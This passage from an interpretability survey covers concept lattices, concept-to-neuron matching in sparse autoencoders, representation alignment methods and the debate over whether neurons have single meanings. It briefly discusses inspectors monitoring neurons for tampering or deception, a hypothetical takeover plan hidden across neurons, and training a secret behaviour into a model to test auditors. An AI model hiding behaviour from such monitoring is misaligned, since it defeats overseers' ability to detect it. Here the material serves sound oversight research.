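The number of formal concepts can double with each new attribute. Suppose there are 20 objects and 20 attributes, and each object lacks exactly one attribute, different for each object. Then every set of attributes is exactly what some group of objects has in common, so the lattice has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) concepts.

Hirth and Hanika found this growth in five networks that recognise fruit and vegetables. With 16 neurons in the last hidden layer, the lattices had between 126,487 and 134,100 concepts. With 32 neurons, they had roughly 3.5 to 3.8 million. The networks distinguished only 131 kinds, so nearly all the concepts have no name. Using only the "above the threshold" attributes cut the 16-neuron lattices to between 5,200 and 6,573 concepts, still far too many for a person to read. The networks could also merge concepts that people separate. After thresholding,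 one no longer distinguished a plum from a type of cherry.

A computer can analyse a lattice of this size, and an inspector can examine just the part around one concept, but she then needs to know which part matters. Dependence between attributes makes the lattice smaller because each entailment rules out some combinations, as it did when the four animals produced eight concepts instead of 16.

### Training a network level by level

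Engineers can use a lattice to train a model instead of looking for one in a finished model. Earlier bottleneck models put all their concepts in one layer, although early layers of image networks tend to represent simpler and more general features than later ones. *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) trains different parts of a network on different levels of a lattice.

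The method builds a lattice from a table of classes and their attributes. For 50 animals and 85 attributes, the lattice has 64,315 concepts on 26 levels. To match levels to blocks of layers, the method sorts the network's states after each block into as many clusters as there are classes, and counts how many different classes the average cluster contains. It then looks for a lattice level whose concepts cover a similar number of classes. General levels usually match early blocks, where the classes are still mixed together.

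At each chosen block, the network must predict the attributes on that level and the group of classes that remain possible. In the four-animal example, an earlier block might predict that an animal lays eggs, which leaves the sparrow, the penguin and the salmon. A later block might detect feathers and rule out the salmon. The network multiplies each class's score at one stage by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on that class's score at the previous stage, so a class that drops out early rarely returns.

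The main experiments used only two levels of each lattice. They covered 100 classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the 50 animals of a dataset called AwA2, and the 100 classes of small pictures in CIFAR100. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly:

| Model | ImageNet100 | AwA2 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice levels at different blocks | 91.9 | 92.1 | 79.5 |
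| Lattice levels all after the last block | 88.4 | 88.3 | 82.4 |
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 88.3 | 90.4 | 76.6 |
| Best of ten earlier designs | 88.3 | 93.1 | 79.1 |
| Hierarchy written by GPT-4 | 91.5 | 92.7 | 80.4 |

Spreading the levels through the network helped on two datasets and hurt on the third. The states also clustered by class more cleanly than those of any earlier design, though the training partly rewards this. When Vemuri and colleagues gave the ImageNet model the wrong group of classes half the time, its accuracy fell from 91.4% to 29.0%. This is good evidence that the groups have to be right, but they may not have to come from a formal lattice, since GPT-4's hierarchy did about as well.

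Vemuri and colleagues also argue that the lattice reduces concept leakage. When they switched off a random 1% of the attributes, the lattice model's accuracy on ImageNet fell to 60.6%, while the GPT-4 version still reached 89.2%. On CIFAR100, the figures were 51.1% and 76.2%. They conclude that the lattice model uses its attributes, while the GPT-4 version gets its information elsewhere. On AwA2, however, both models lost less than one point.

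The ImageNet result has a less favourable explanation. Each class has about 18 of the 700 attributes, so switching off seven at random would, on average, remove a true attribute from fewer than a fifth of the classes. The fall of 31 percentage points suggests that the model also relies on the exact values of attributes the image lacks. Mahinpei and colleagues found this kind of leakage in their digit test. Parisini and colleagues' leakage scores would be a better test for it.

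The most accurate ImageNet model was also trained with very little weight on the attribute labels. Increasing that weight a hundredfold raised attribute accuracy from 88.5% to 95.2% but lowered classification accuracy from 91.9% to about 88%. If the measure counts every label equally, a model that always answered "no" would have scored higher than 95.2%, because about 97% of the attribute labels in this dataset are "no".

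Some of the labels are wrong. GPT-3 generated the attributes for ImageNet100 and CIFAR100, and those for the electric ray include both "fish" and "mammal". In a lattice, this error puts the electric ray below "mammal" and gives "fish" and "mammal" a common member.

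## Matching many concepts to many units

Most methods that match concepts with directions, blocks or lattices look for a function, which sends each concept to one place in the model. Some researchers think this is a mistake and propose a relation instead, in which "tiger" may correspond to several neurons and each of those neurons to several concepts. A table with a row for each concept and a column for each neuron can record any such relation, with a cross wherever a concept and a neuron correspond. A one-to-one map is the special case with exactly one cross in every row and every column.

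### Two directions that need not agree

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, work out such a relation for sparse autoencoders. They treat a human concept as the set of inputs it applies to, and a neuron (here, an entry in the autoencoder's dictionary) as the set of inputs on which its activation is positive. Researchers already name entries by looking at such inputs, so the definition mostly makes an existing practice explicit.

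An inspector can then look up which neurons fire on every example of a concept, or which inputs make every neuron in a group fire. Suppose neuron 1 fires on tigers and lions, neuron 2 on tigers and zebras, and neuron 3 on tigers and cars. She finds all three neurons if she starts from "tiger", and both tigers and cars if she starts from neuron 3. If she had assigned "tiger" to neuron 3 alone, she would mistake every car for a tiger. Only tigers activate all three neurons, so the group identifies the concept even though no single neuron does.

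In terms of formal concept analysis, the inputs are objects and the neurons are attributes. A concept lies inside the common region of a group of neurons exactly when every neuron in the group fires on the whole concept. Finding all the neurons that fire on the whole concept, and then all the inputs on which those neurons fire together, is therefore a closure operation, and it may add inputs outside the concept. If the dictionary contained only neuron 3, which fires on tigers and cars, the closure of "tiger" would be "tiger or car".

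Zhang and colleagues measured the disagreement on artificial data with overlapping concepts. They chose the best group of neurons for each concept, then checked which concept fitted that group best. For concepts whose neurons also fired together across all of another concept, the best fit was a different concept at least 80% of the time. For concepts that lay inside another concept's region and contained no others, this happened less than 5% of the time.

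A neuron that seems to mix concepts may match a single concept that people have no word for. Zhang and colleagues cite Nick Cammarata's suggestion that a well-known neuron responding to cats and cars detects a shape common to both.

### What one neuron can separate

In the simplest sparse autoencoders, the states that activate a neuron are all those on one side of a flat boundary, as with Xiong's attributes. Whether one neuron can separate a concept C from everything else, D, depends on their convex hulls. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex region that contains it, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. Zhang and colleagues prove that one neuron can separate C from D exactly when

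conv(C) ∩ conv(D) = ∅,

that is, when the two hulls have no point in common. (With infinitely many examples, the condition must also cover points that the hull of D only approaches.) The condition is necessary because a flat boundary with two examples on one side also has every point between them on that side. It is sufficient because two closed, bounded convex regions that don't meet always have room for a flat boundary between them.

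If several neurons have to fire together, each can exclude different outsiders, so the condition becomes weaker:

conv(C) ∩ D = ∅.

Now the concept's hull only has to exclude the outsiders themselves. This requirement remains because a region where several such neurons all fire is also convex.

For example, suppose an axis records temperature, with cold things between 0 and 1, warm things between 2 and 3, and hot things between 4 and 5. No single neuron can separate "warm", because the hull of the cold and hot things runs from 0 to 5 and includes the warm things. Two neurons can separate it if one fires above 1.5, on warm and hot things, and the other fires below 3.5, on cold and warm things, since only warm things activate both. But no group of neurons firing together can pick out "cold or hot", because the hull of that concept contains the warm things. For the same reason, if the states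 for dogs are surrounded by those for other mammals, no group can isolate "mammal that is not a dog".

Matching concepts to groups of neurons also weakens the argument that there are too many concepts. If each concept can use one neuron or a pair, 491 neurons form 491 + (491 × 490)/2 = 120,786 groups, slightly more than the number of synsets in Open English Wordnet. This is only an upper limit, since different groups may fire on the same inputs. The theorems are also about what some autoencoder could represent, and training may not find that autoencoder.

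In trained autoencoders, groups of neurons often matched a concept better than single neurons did. For an artificial concept surrounded by others, the F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.405 with one neuron to 0.887 with seven. For photographs of tench, a kind of fish, it rose from 0.446 to 0.768 with five neurons. For sentences from one-star Yelp reviews, three neurons raised it only from 0.541 to 0.590. Across all the settings, 12 of 15 real concepts scored best with a single neuron in a Top-K autoencoder, which keeps only the k largest activations. In that design, competition between neurons also shapes each region, which need not be convex.

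### A test on Gemma-2-2B

Zhang and colleagues then applied the method to 36 sparse autoencoders trained on Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. They used the 168,964 tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist of English letters. Each token followed two example lines about first letters, and the autoencoders encoded the model's state for that token after layer 12. The human concepts mainly concerned spelling, such as "starts with s" and "starts with st". These are convenient because it is clear which tokens belong to each concept and which concepts contain others.

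For each concept, the researchers took the neuron that fired on the fewest tokens while firing on at least 70% of the concept's tokens. They counted it as a match if, on test tokens, it still met that threshold and at least 70% of the tokens that activated it belonged to the concept. Only 5% of the 936 letter-autoencoder pairs passed. The most common result, at 55%, was a neuron that fired on nearly all of the letter's tokens and on many others, typically 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter has. For example, the neuron for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". These neurons seem to detect something like "the letter near the start". Choosing the neuron with the best F1 score instead also gave a match in only 5% of cases.

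Next, they tested whether the neurons preserved the order of the concepts. Every token that starts with "st" starts with "s", so the region for "st" should lie inside the region for "s". Across all the autoencoders there were 58,104 such pairs, and only 0.8% were strictly nested. As controls, the researchers replaced some of the smaller concepts with random subsets of the larger ones:

| Smaller concept in larger concept | Nested | Same region | Neither contains the other | No usable neuron for the larger concept |
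|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-letter prefix in first letter | 0.3% | 38.2% | 26.8% | 34.3% |
| Random subset of the letter | 0.1% | 64.1% | 1.4% | 34.3% |
| Word list in its group (weekdays in time) | 12.4% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 6.6% |
| Random subset of the group | 0.8% | 79.0% | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| All pairs except controls | 0.8% | 39.4% | 29.3% | 30.1% |

In the few remaining cases, the order was reversed. The random subsets rarely ended up outside the larger concept's region, which shows that the broken order is real. One cause is that a prefix often lies in the regions of both its letters. In one autoencoder, "tw" was matched to the neuron for "w", which fired on fewer tokens than the neuron for "t", so "tw" ended up under the wrong letter.

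The last test in this direction went from a concept to its neuron, then to the smallest human concept that contained at least 70% of that neuron's tokens. This led back to the original concept for only 0.3% of concepts, compared with 6% for letters.

The results look better when the search starts from the neurons. Zhang and colleagues paired neurons with broader ones that fired on at least 70% of the same tokens, choosing the broader neuron that fired on the fewest tokens overall. They had an AI model write a short rule for each neuron and tested the rules on new tokens. When the broader neuron fired on less than 1% of all tokens, 70% of the pairs read as a specific term under a general one. For example, neurons for Reuters and for CNN were both paired with one for news media. But the 70% figure comes from 40 pairs, and in 87% of all pairs, the broader neuron fired on more than 10% of all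 tokens. Of the pairs tested from that group, only 3% read as a specific term under a general one.

The gap between 0.8% and 70% doesn't measure how much better one direction works, because the two tests used different concepts. Also, an AI model can describe almost any set of tokens, while the search for a neuron to match a human concept was limited to existing neurons.

### The dictionary or the model

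These results are mainly about the dictionaries. A simple linear classifier, trained with labels on the same states, identified a token's first letter 95.8% of the time, so the states contained this information even though the autoencoders rarely gave a letter its own neuron. The autoencoders' settings also mattered, and about half of the letters survived the round trip in small Top-K autoencoders with 20 to 40 active neurons per token. Since autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, a poor match in one dictionary is weak evidence about the model itself.

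A dictionary can split a concept across several neurons even when the model represents that concept well. In a 4,000-neuron autoencoder, the neuron for "s" missed 682 test tokens that start with "s". On 306 of them, a neuron for the sequence "st" carried the information about the letter instead. Only 56% of the tokens that activated the "st" neuron start with "s"; it also fires on "RestController". The regions where the two neurons fire therefore overlap, but neither contains the other, which doesn't fit the usual description of a specific feature absorbing a general one. Zhang and colleagues found 7,067 neurons that took over from a letter's neuron in this way, and in almost no case was one neuron's region nested inside the other's.

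Some of the mismatch does come from Gemma. Many of the tokens that a letter's neuron missed were non-English, such as Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber". Where the neuron was broader than its letter, the classifier typically got 36% of the missed tokens right, compared with 97% of those the neuron caught. The model seems to represent the first letter of these words only weakly.

Results from a spelling task may not apply to other concepts. Language models receive tokens whole and seldom need their first letters to predict text, so a dictionary gains little by devoting neurons to those letters. In the word lists, 60% of the pairs were not nested, which suggests that concepts based on meaning can cause trouble too. However, there were only 11 such pairs in each autoencoder, and the researchers put together the broader groups, such as "time", themselves. All the inputs were single tokens,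 so the test can't show how a dictionary handles a concept like "the camera has been tampered with", which depends on a whole passage. The method also counts any positive activation as firing. A neuron that responds strongly to words starting with "b" and faintly to "getBean" might match the letter better with a higher threshold.

### Matching patterns of relations

All these comparisons take one concept at a time. Churchland's tetrahedra suggested matching a whole pattern of distances at once. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) turned a similar idea into a practical method in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*. They choose a set of inputs, called anchors, and replace each state's coordinates with that state's cosine similarities to the anchors' states.

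Suppose two anchors lie at 0 and 90 degrees in a plane and a new state lies at 30 degrees. Its relative representation is (cos 30°, cos 60°), or (0.87, 0.5). If another network has the same arrangement turned by 45 degrees, every coordinate changes but the two cosines stay the same. Parts of separately trained networks can then exchange states without further training. The anchors must be well chosen, because with only the anchor at 0 degrees, states at 30 and −30 degrees would have the same representation. Both networks also need the same anchors, so the method still depends on some known matches.

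Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport does without them. In its simplest form, it takes a table of distances between items in each system, D and D′, and looks for the pairing π that minimises

Σ (D(i, j) − D′(π(i), π(j)))²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of items i and j. Suppose the distances in one system are AB = 3, AC = 4 and BC = 5, and in the other XY = 5, XZ = 3 and YZ = 4. A has distances 3 and 4, and so does Z, so A must be Z. By the same reasoning B is X and C is Y, and the sum is zero. In practice, programs use soft pairings and many starting points, because a search can get stuck on a poor match.

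*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (Kawakita et al., 2023) used this method to compare people with language models. Participants rated how similar pairs of colours from a set of 93 looked, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from the colours' numerical codes. The researchers then matched each set of ratings with those of people with typical colour vision, without using labels that identified the colours. They also tried LAB and RGB, two standard ways of describing colours numerically.

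| Matched with typical colour vision | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Random guessing would match 1.1% of items correctly. LAB had a higher correlation than GPT-3.5 but fewer correct matches, so correlation alone doesn't show how well individual items correspond. The GPT-4 result is striking, but it is based on the model's ratings, not its latent space.

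*Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) matched the final-layer internal states of 27 image networks for pictures of 1,854 objects with 4.7 million human judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out. The best network, which had learned from images with captions, matched only 26.2% of the objects correctly. Several networks of this kind reached about 20% and put about half of the objects in the right category. Networks trained on images alone did no better than chance on individual objects, although some had correlations with human judgements of around 0.4. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that language helps a network learn fine distinctions like those people make.

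Numbers are a simpler case. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, collected language models' states for the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about counting, comparison, arithmetic and other tasks. They shifted, rotated and rescaled the nine points from one task to fit those from another. The remaining mismatch averaged 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers. In Qwen2.5-Math, the states for different tasks lay mostly in different subspaces, but linear maps between them usually gave correlations of 0.8 to 0.9. So "three" has no single direction that serves every task, but its position relative to the other numbers stays similar. Nine points in so many dimensions are easy to fit, which may be why even the shuffled numbers fitted fairly well.

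In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, the same researchers (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) found a similar pattern in a wider vocabulary. They studied how a word's state shifts when the context draws attention to, say, its category or the feelings it evokes. No single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variation in these shifts. To predict the shift for a new word in one model, they averaged that model's shifts for other words, giving more weight to words whose shifts in a second model resembled the new word's. The predictions were better than chance, so the second model provided useful information about the first without sharing its axes.

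### When several matches are equally good

Distances alone can't always determine which item is which, as Churchland's symmetrical tetrahedra showed. A symmetry is a reshuffling that leaves every distance unchanged, and each one produces another match with the same score.

*More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (Xu and Kanan, 2026) shows how symmetry makes matching ambiguous, using nine evenly spaced hues on a colour circle. The circle matches itself perfectly in 18 ways, nine by rotation and nine more with the order reversed, but only one of these matches is correct. Running the search from 320 starting points instead of 5 made almost no difference, and adding more evenly spaced hues wouldn't help either. People's judgements of nine such colours are uneven enough to break the symmetry, and with enough searching the program matched every colour correctly.

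Choosing better items can also help. Xu and Kanan took 93 representations from 12 image networks and aligned one half of each representation's units with the other half, so they knew the correct match. With the evenly spaced hues, 75% of the matches were badly wrong, compared with only 2% for nine colours chosen to avoid symmetry. Even with those nine colours, only about 53% of the matches were correct for every colour.

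*Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition for a unique match between the states of two models of the same data. The match is unique exactly when no symmetry preserves both the distances between states and how densely the data fill each region. Points spread evenly over a sphere don't meet this condition, because every rotation leaves their distribution unchanged. Three off-centre clusters of different sizes can be enough to meet it. Syrota and colleagues prove that almost any distribution of data meets it, since a small bump in density in the right place breaks a symmetry. However, some common training methods push states towards an even spread, which removes the information that would identify the match.

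Their result also requires a distance that both models share. Straight-line distances between states may differ between models, because two models can represent the same data but stretch the space differently. Syrota and colleagues instead measure distances along the data, which they can calculate from each model. Nobody can calculate these distances for a person, so comparisons with human concepts have to rely on similarity judgements.

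Near-symmetries also make matching harder, because swapping two similar concepts, such as "warmth" and "empathy", would barely change a table of distances. In Xu and Kanan's tests on the 93 colours, the program always confused at least one pair of near-identical shades.

An inspector who can confidently label a few states may be able to work out the rest from the distances between them. For example, distances alone allow 14 ways to match the days of the week to seven evenly spaced points on a circle. Identifying Monday leaves two, which run in opposite directions, and identifying Tuesday as well leaves one.

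### What stops a match from being empty

We learn less from a match between concepts and neurons when the rules for matching are looser. Suppose every token activates a different combination of neurons. Any list of tokens, even a random one, can then be described exactly by listing the combinations its tokens activate. Zhang and colleagues' weakest standard requires only that a neuron fire on every instance of a concept, so a neuron that fires on everything meets it for every concept. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar objection to loose definitions of computation, under which almost any physical object would count as running any program.

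Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a version of this for neural networks. They examine a test of whether a network follows a given algorithm. Researchers choose a map between the network's states and the algorithm's variables, then replace the part of a state that stands for one variable with the corresponding part from another input. The network passes if its output changes as the algorithm predicts. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any network passes this test for any algorithm. In one experiment, language models with random weights scored 100% on the test for the task of working out who receives something in a sentence.

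Defenders of such maps respond by limiting in advance which maps are allowed. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (both alike or both different). A rotation of its states was enough to reveal the expected steps. Sutter and colleagues agree that their result doesn't apply if the maps must be linear. But *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps also find false variables by linking features that have no causal connection in the model. In one test, a subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

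Another safeguard is to compare each match with what chance would produce. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) shows that similarity scores between networks can rise simply because the layers are wide or because researchers pick the best of many pairs of layers. After correction for these effects, networks still matched on which items are close neighbours, but most of the apparent similarity in overall structure disappeared. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) makes a similar correction by shuffling which items correspond and repeating the whole search for the best layers. Zhang and colleagues' relation isn't trivial by this standard. With a 70% threshold and one neuron per concept, it failed most of the time, and it gave different results for real prefixes than for random subsets.

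Geiger and colleagues also set out three conditions for part of a network to represent something. The part must carry information about the thing, the network must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the thing. The tests on Gemma and the similarity comparisons address only the first condition. Sakata and colleagues' edits also address the second, because exchanging one country for another often changed the model's answer.

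The third condition is a problem for researchers who choose labels by how well they fit. When the neuron for "b" fires on "getBean", it could be a false detection of "starts with b" or a correct detection of "b near the start". If researchers always choose the label that fits best, they will rarely find a neuron in error. Geiger and colleagues suggest that a simpler description may sometimes be the better explanation even if it fits less exactly. An inspector who monitors a neuron for signs of camera tampering has a similar reason to fix its label beforehand, because if she adjusted the label to fit every new activation, she could never discover that the neuron had missed a case.

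## Whether a partial map from human concepts is enough

An inspector who only wants to know whether someone has tampered with the camera may need labels for just a handful of neurons. Whether she can safely leave the rest unlabeled depends partly on coverage, meaning how much of what the model represents has a human name. It also depends on her purpose, because answering one question requires fewer labels than describing the whole state or editing part of it.

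### Measuring coverage

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for how much of a network's decisions a set of concepts accounts for. They take the dot product of a state with each concept's vector and set low values to zero. A small extra network rebuilds the state from these readings alone, and the original network's later layers turn the rebuilt state into an answer. If these answers have accuracy A, the original network has accuracy M, and random guessing has accuracy R, then

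completeness = (A − R) / (M − R).

A score of 1 means the readings preserve enough for the network to do its task as well as before, and a score of 0 means they are no better than guessing.

In a network that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, four concepts scored 0.97. The network was right about 90% of the time and guessing gives 50%, so predictions from the four concepts alone were about 89% accurate. But an algorithm found these concepts, and people interpreted them afterwards from the nearest phrases. One concept's vector lay close to phrases containing words like "worst" and "awful", and another's lay close to phrases containing "excellent" and "wonderful". The score also covers only what is relevant to telling positive reviews from negative ones, and the four concepts capture little else about a film.

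Leaving one concept out of a map can make it useless for predicting a network's output. Yeh and colleagues imagine a network that checks whether the number of concepts present is odd. Each concept is present half the time, independently of the others. Knowing whether each concept but one is present gives only a 50% chance of predicting the answer, so the completeness is 0. Adding the last concept raises the completeness to 1.

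A high score can mislead too, because the extra network can use any information that has leaked into the readings. We can learn little about human-named concepts from Guide Labs' 87.6% for Steerling-8B, because that figure includes the unnamed ones.

Nobody has a comparable score for everything a large language model represents. Chris Olah of Anthropic, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, has suggested that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Human concepts can also be missing from a model. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared image networks with people's judgements of which of three pictures was the odd one out. Concepts related to food and animals were easy to recover from the networks, but those related to sports or royalty were not.

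### Whether existing words are enough

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. One of their examples is a surprising move that the Go program AlphaGo made in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, because people still have not identified the general idea behind it. The researchers expect a machine's concept to differ from a human one even when the two are similar, so they recommend giving the machine's concept a new name. The "airplane" axis that Chen and colleagues found, which responded to pale objects against blue, would be a good candidate for renaming.

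They accept that people may always be able to describe a new concept by combining old words, but argue that the description could be too long to use. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we couldn't form "houseboat". They also doubt that larger models will come to share our concepts, because a system with superhuman abilities must know things that people don't.

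The case is considerably weaker if we accept that English may be able to describe a machine's concepts even when it has no words for them. Where it can, the missing word is only an inconvenience, because an engineer can add one. This doesn't help anyone who wants a basis, though, because every added word makes the vocabulary longer.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested new words on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. They added a word to its vocabulary and trained only that word's vector, so that asking for an answer of that kind produced, for example, flattery. They then asked the model what the word meant. A second model summarised its replies as an instruction, which the researchers used in place of the word. The table shows how far each method moved the answers from the model's usual behaviour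 (0%) to that of the training examples (100%):

| Quality of the answer | New word | Description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

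Ordinary English thus captured most of what the learned vectors did, while single words did much worse. However, these were all human concepts. The closest thing to a machine's own concept was whether a stronger model would assign an answer a higher probability than a reference answer. When the prompt used a new word for this quality, 67% of the answers had it, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead.

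Familiar words can also mislead. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, its output included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" then cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. An inspector who relied on a model's own labels could see "lack" and not realize that it referred to brevity.

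### What AlphaZero taught grandmasters

People can also learn a machine's concept without having a word for it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for new concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They compared the line of play it chose with lines it considered and rejected. For each comparison, they looked for a vector with few nonzero entries whose dot product with the state was consistently higher along one line than the other.

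They then tried to teach each candidate concept to a weaker version of the network, using positions that illustrated it. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also required each vector to be easier to rebuild from the states in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This eliminated 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

Four grandmasters solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42%, and from 38% to 44%. Each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so the smallest gain was a single puzzle. Altogether, correct answers rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. There was no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from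 getting used to AlphaZero's style.

Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero often combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. One of the new concepts had strong links to "space" and "recapture", which chess players already know. This is some evidence that most machine concepts are within human reach, but the researchers had selected the concepts for being teachable. The high rejection rate doesn't show that the other concepts were beyond people, because many of them probably represented known ideas or applied to only one position.

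### Cammarata's case for readable neurons

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay argues that most neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts follow one pattern that observers had not recognised.

A layer's neurons are the axes of its latent space, so they always form a basis. If Cammarata is right and each neuron also has one describable meaning, the layer has a basis of meaningful concepts, which critics consider impossible. Those concepts would come from training, however, and many familiar human concepts would have no axis of their own. Arora and Wu (2026) provide some support for working with the neuron basis. They found that neurons gave about as sparse an account of a language model's computations as sparse autoencoder features did.

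Cammarata's main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image network from 2014. In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues described it as responding to both cats and cars, but Cammarata's essay describes it as a detector of V shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to foxes and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

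An older explanation, *what are polysemantic neurons*, reports that researchers had looked for a feature shared by the things polysemantic neurons respond to, and found responses only to cats and cars. One such feature might be sleekness, which one could test with snakes and ferrets. But such a test can miss the shared feature if nobody thinks of the right one. A discussion of *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* uses entropy as an example. Someone without that concept might see a neuron respond to both heat and the mixing of gases and conclude that it has two meanings.

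Cammarata also audited language models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. The estimates treat a neuron's positive and negative responses as two separate "poles". About 90% of the poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In GPT-2 XL, an early language model, about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

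With 500 neurons, sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. The definition of a single meaning is a bigger source of uncertainty. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. One of Cammarata's neurons first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is easy to follow, but no single feature appears in all the inputs.

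*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several standards that researchers use to judge whether a neuron has a single meaning. The neuron might respond to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect one concept, have a short description, play one causal role, or resist division into parts. It can meet one standard and fail another. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) found neurons in an image network whose strongest inputs split into distinct groups that people could name. Such neurons were more common in later layers.

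Many of the meanings Cammarata describes also need a phrase rather than a single word. One neuron tracks the feeling of being in the right when a cheap purchase turns out better than an expensive one. No English word means that, but most people would understand it at once. This fits Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's concession that we can describe some things we have no word for.

Cammarata expects a full map to be easier to make than a partial one, because each neuron that researchers explain limits what its neighbours could mean. On this view, researchers should map the whole network before trying to measure something as vague as deception. Nanda doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects and one for socks might together form part of a plan to take over the world, and researchers couldn't tell that from either label.

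A stricter version of an existing experiment could narrow this disagreement. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) showed an AI judge the images that most strongly activated a neuron and asked whether a single feature explained them all, even one that is hard to name. The stricter version would include fake neurons, each made by merging the activations of two unrelated real ones. If judges found a single meaning in the fakes almost as often as in real neurons, the 90% figure would mean little.

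The researchers would then use the descriptions to predict every neuron's activations on new inputs, including weak activations, and run the model with the predictions in place of the real activations. Before the descriptions were written, they would also train a secret behaviour into the model without telling the people writing them. If the model kept nearly all its abilities and the descriptions were enough to identify the secret behaviour, a fair-minded sceptic should expect human concepts to cover much more of the model than they had thought. If the model lost many abilities, or the secret behaviour depended on activity the descriptions missed, Cammarata's supporters should expect human concepts to cover less.

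### Three uses of a map

To answer a particular question, an inspector needs only a function from states to answers, which exists if no state requires two different answers. The concept vectors don't have to form a basis for this, as the overcomplete vectors for lamp, bed and curtain show. If each concept is either present or absent, the origin can mean all three or none, so an inspector can't tell from it whether there is a lamp. But the inspector can tell whether there is a lamp without a bed, because the answer is "no" in both cases. Every other state also gives a single answer to that question.

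Describing the whole state takes more. If c₁(x) to cₙ(x) are the concept readings for a state x, there must be a function g such that

x = g(c₁(x), …, cₙ(x)),

at least for everything in x that the later layers use. The concepts must therefore be complete, and a unique weighted sum also takes a basis or an extra rule.

Changing one concept takes an edit e with

cᵢ(e(x)) ≠ cᵢ(x), and cⱼ(e(x)) = cⱼ(x) for every other concept j.

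The later layers must also process the edited state as they would a real input with that change. No such edit can make a dog a non-mammal while keeping it a dog. Even when two correlated concepts can be changed separately, changing one may unintentionally change the other. When Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues used their new word for short answers, 72% of the answers were also more probable according to the stronger model, although they hadn't asked for that. With the word for answers containing more numbers, only 10% were more probable.

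The main positions offer different things for each use:

| Position | Answering one question | Describing the whole state | Changing one concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per concept | One number to read, if little else leaks into it | Possible only with a complete vocabulary | The most direct method, if the concepts can change separately |
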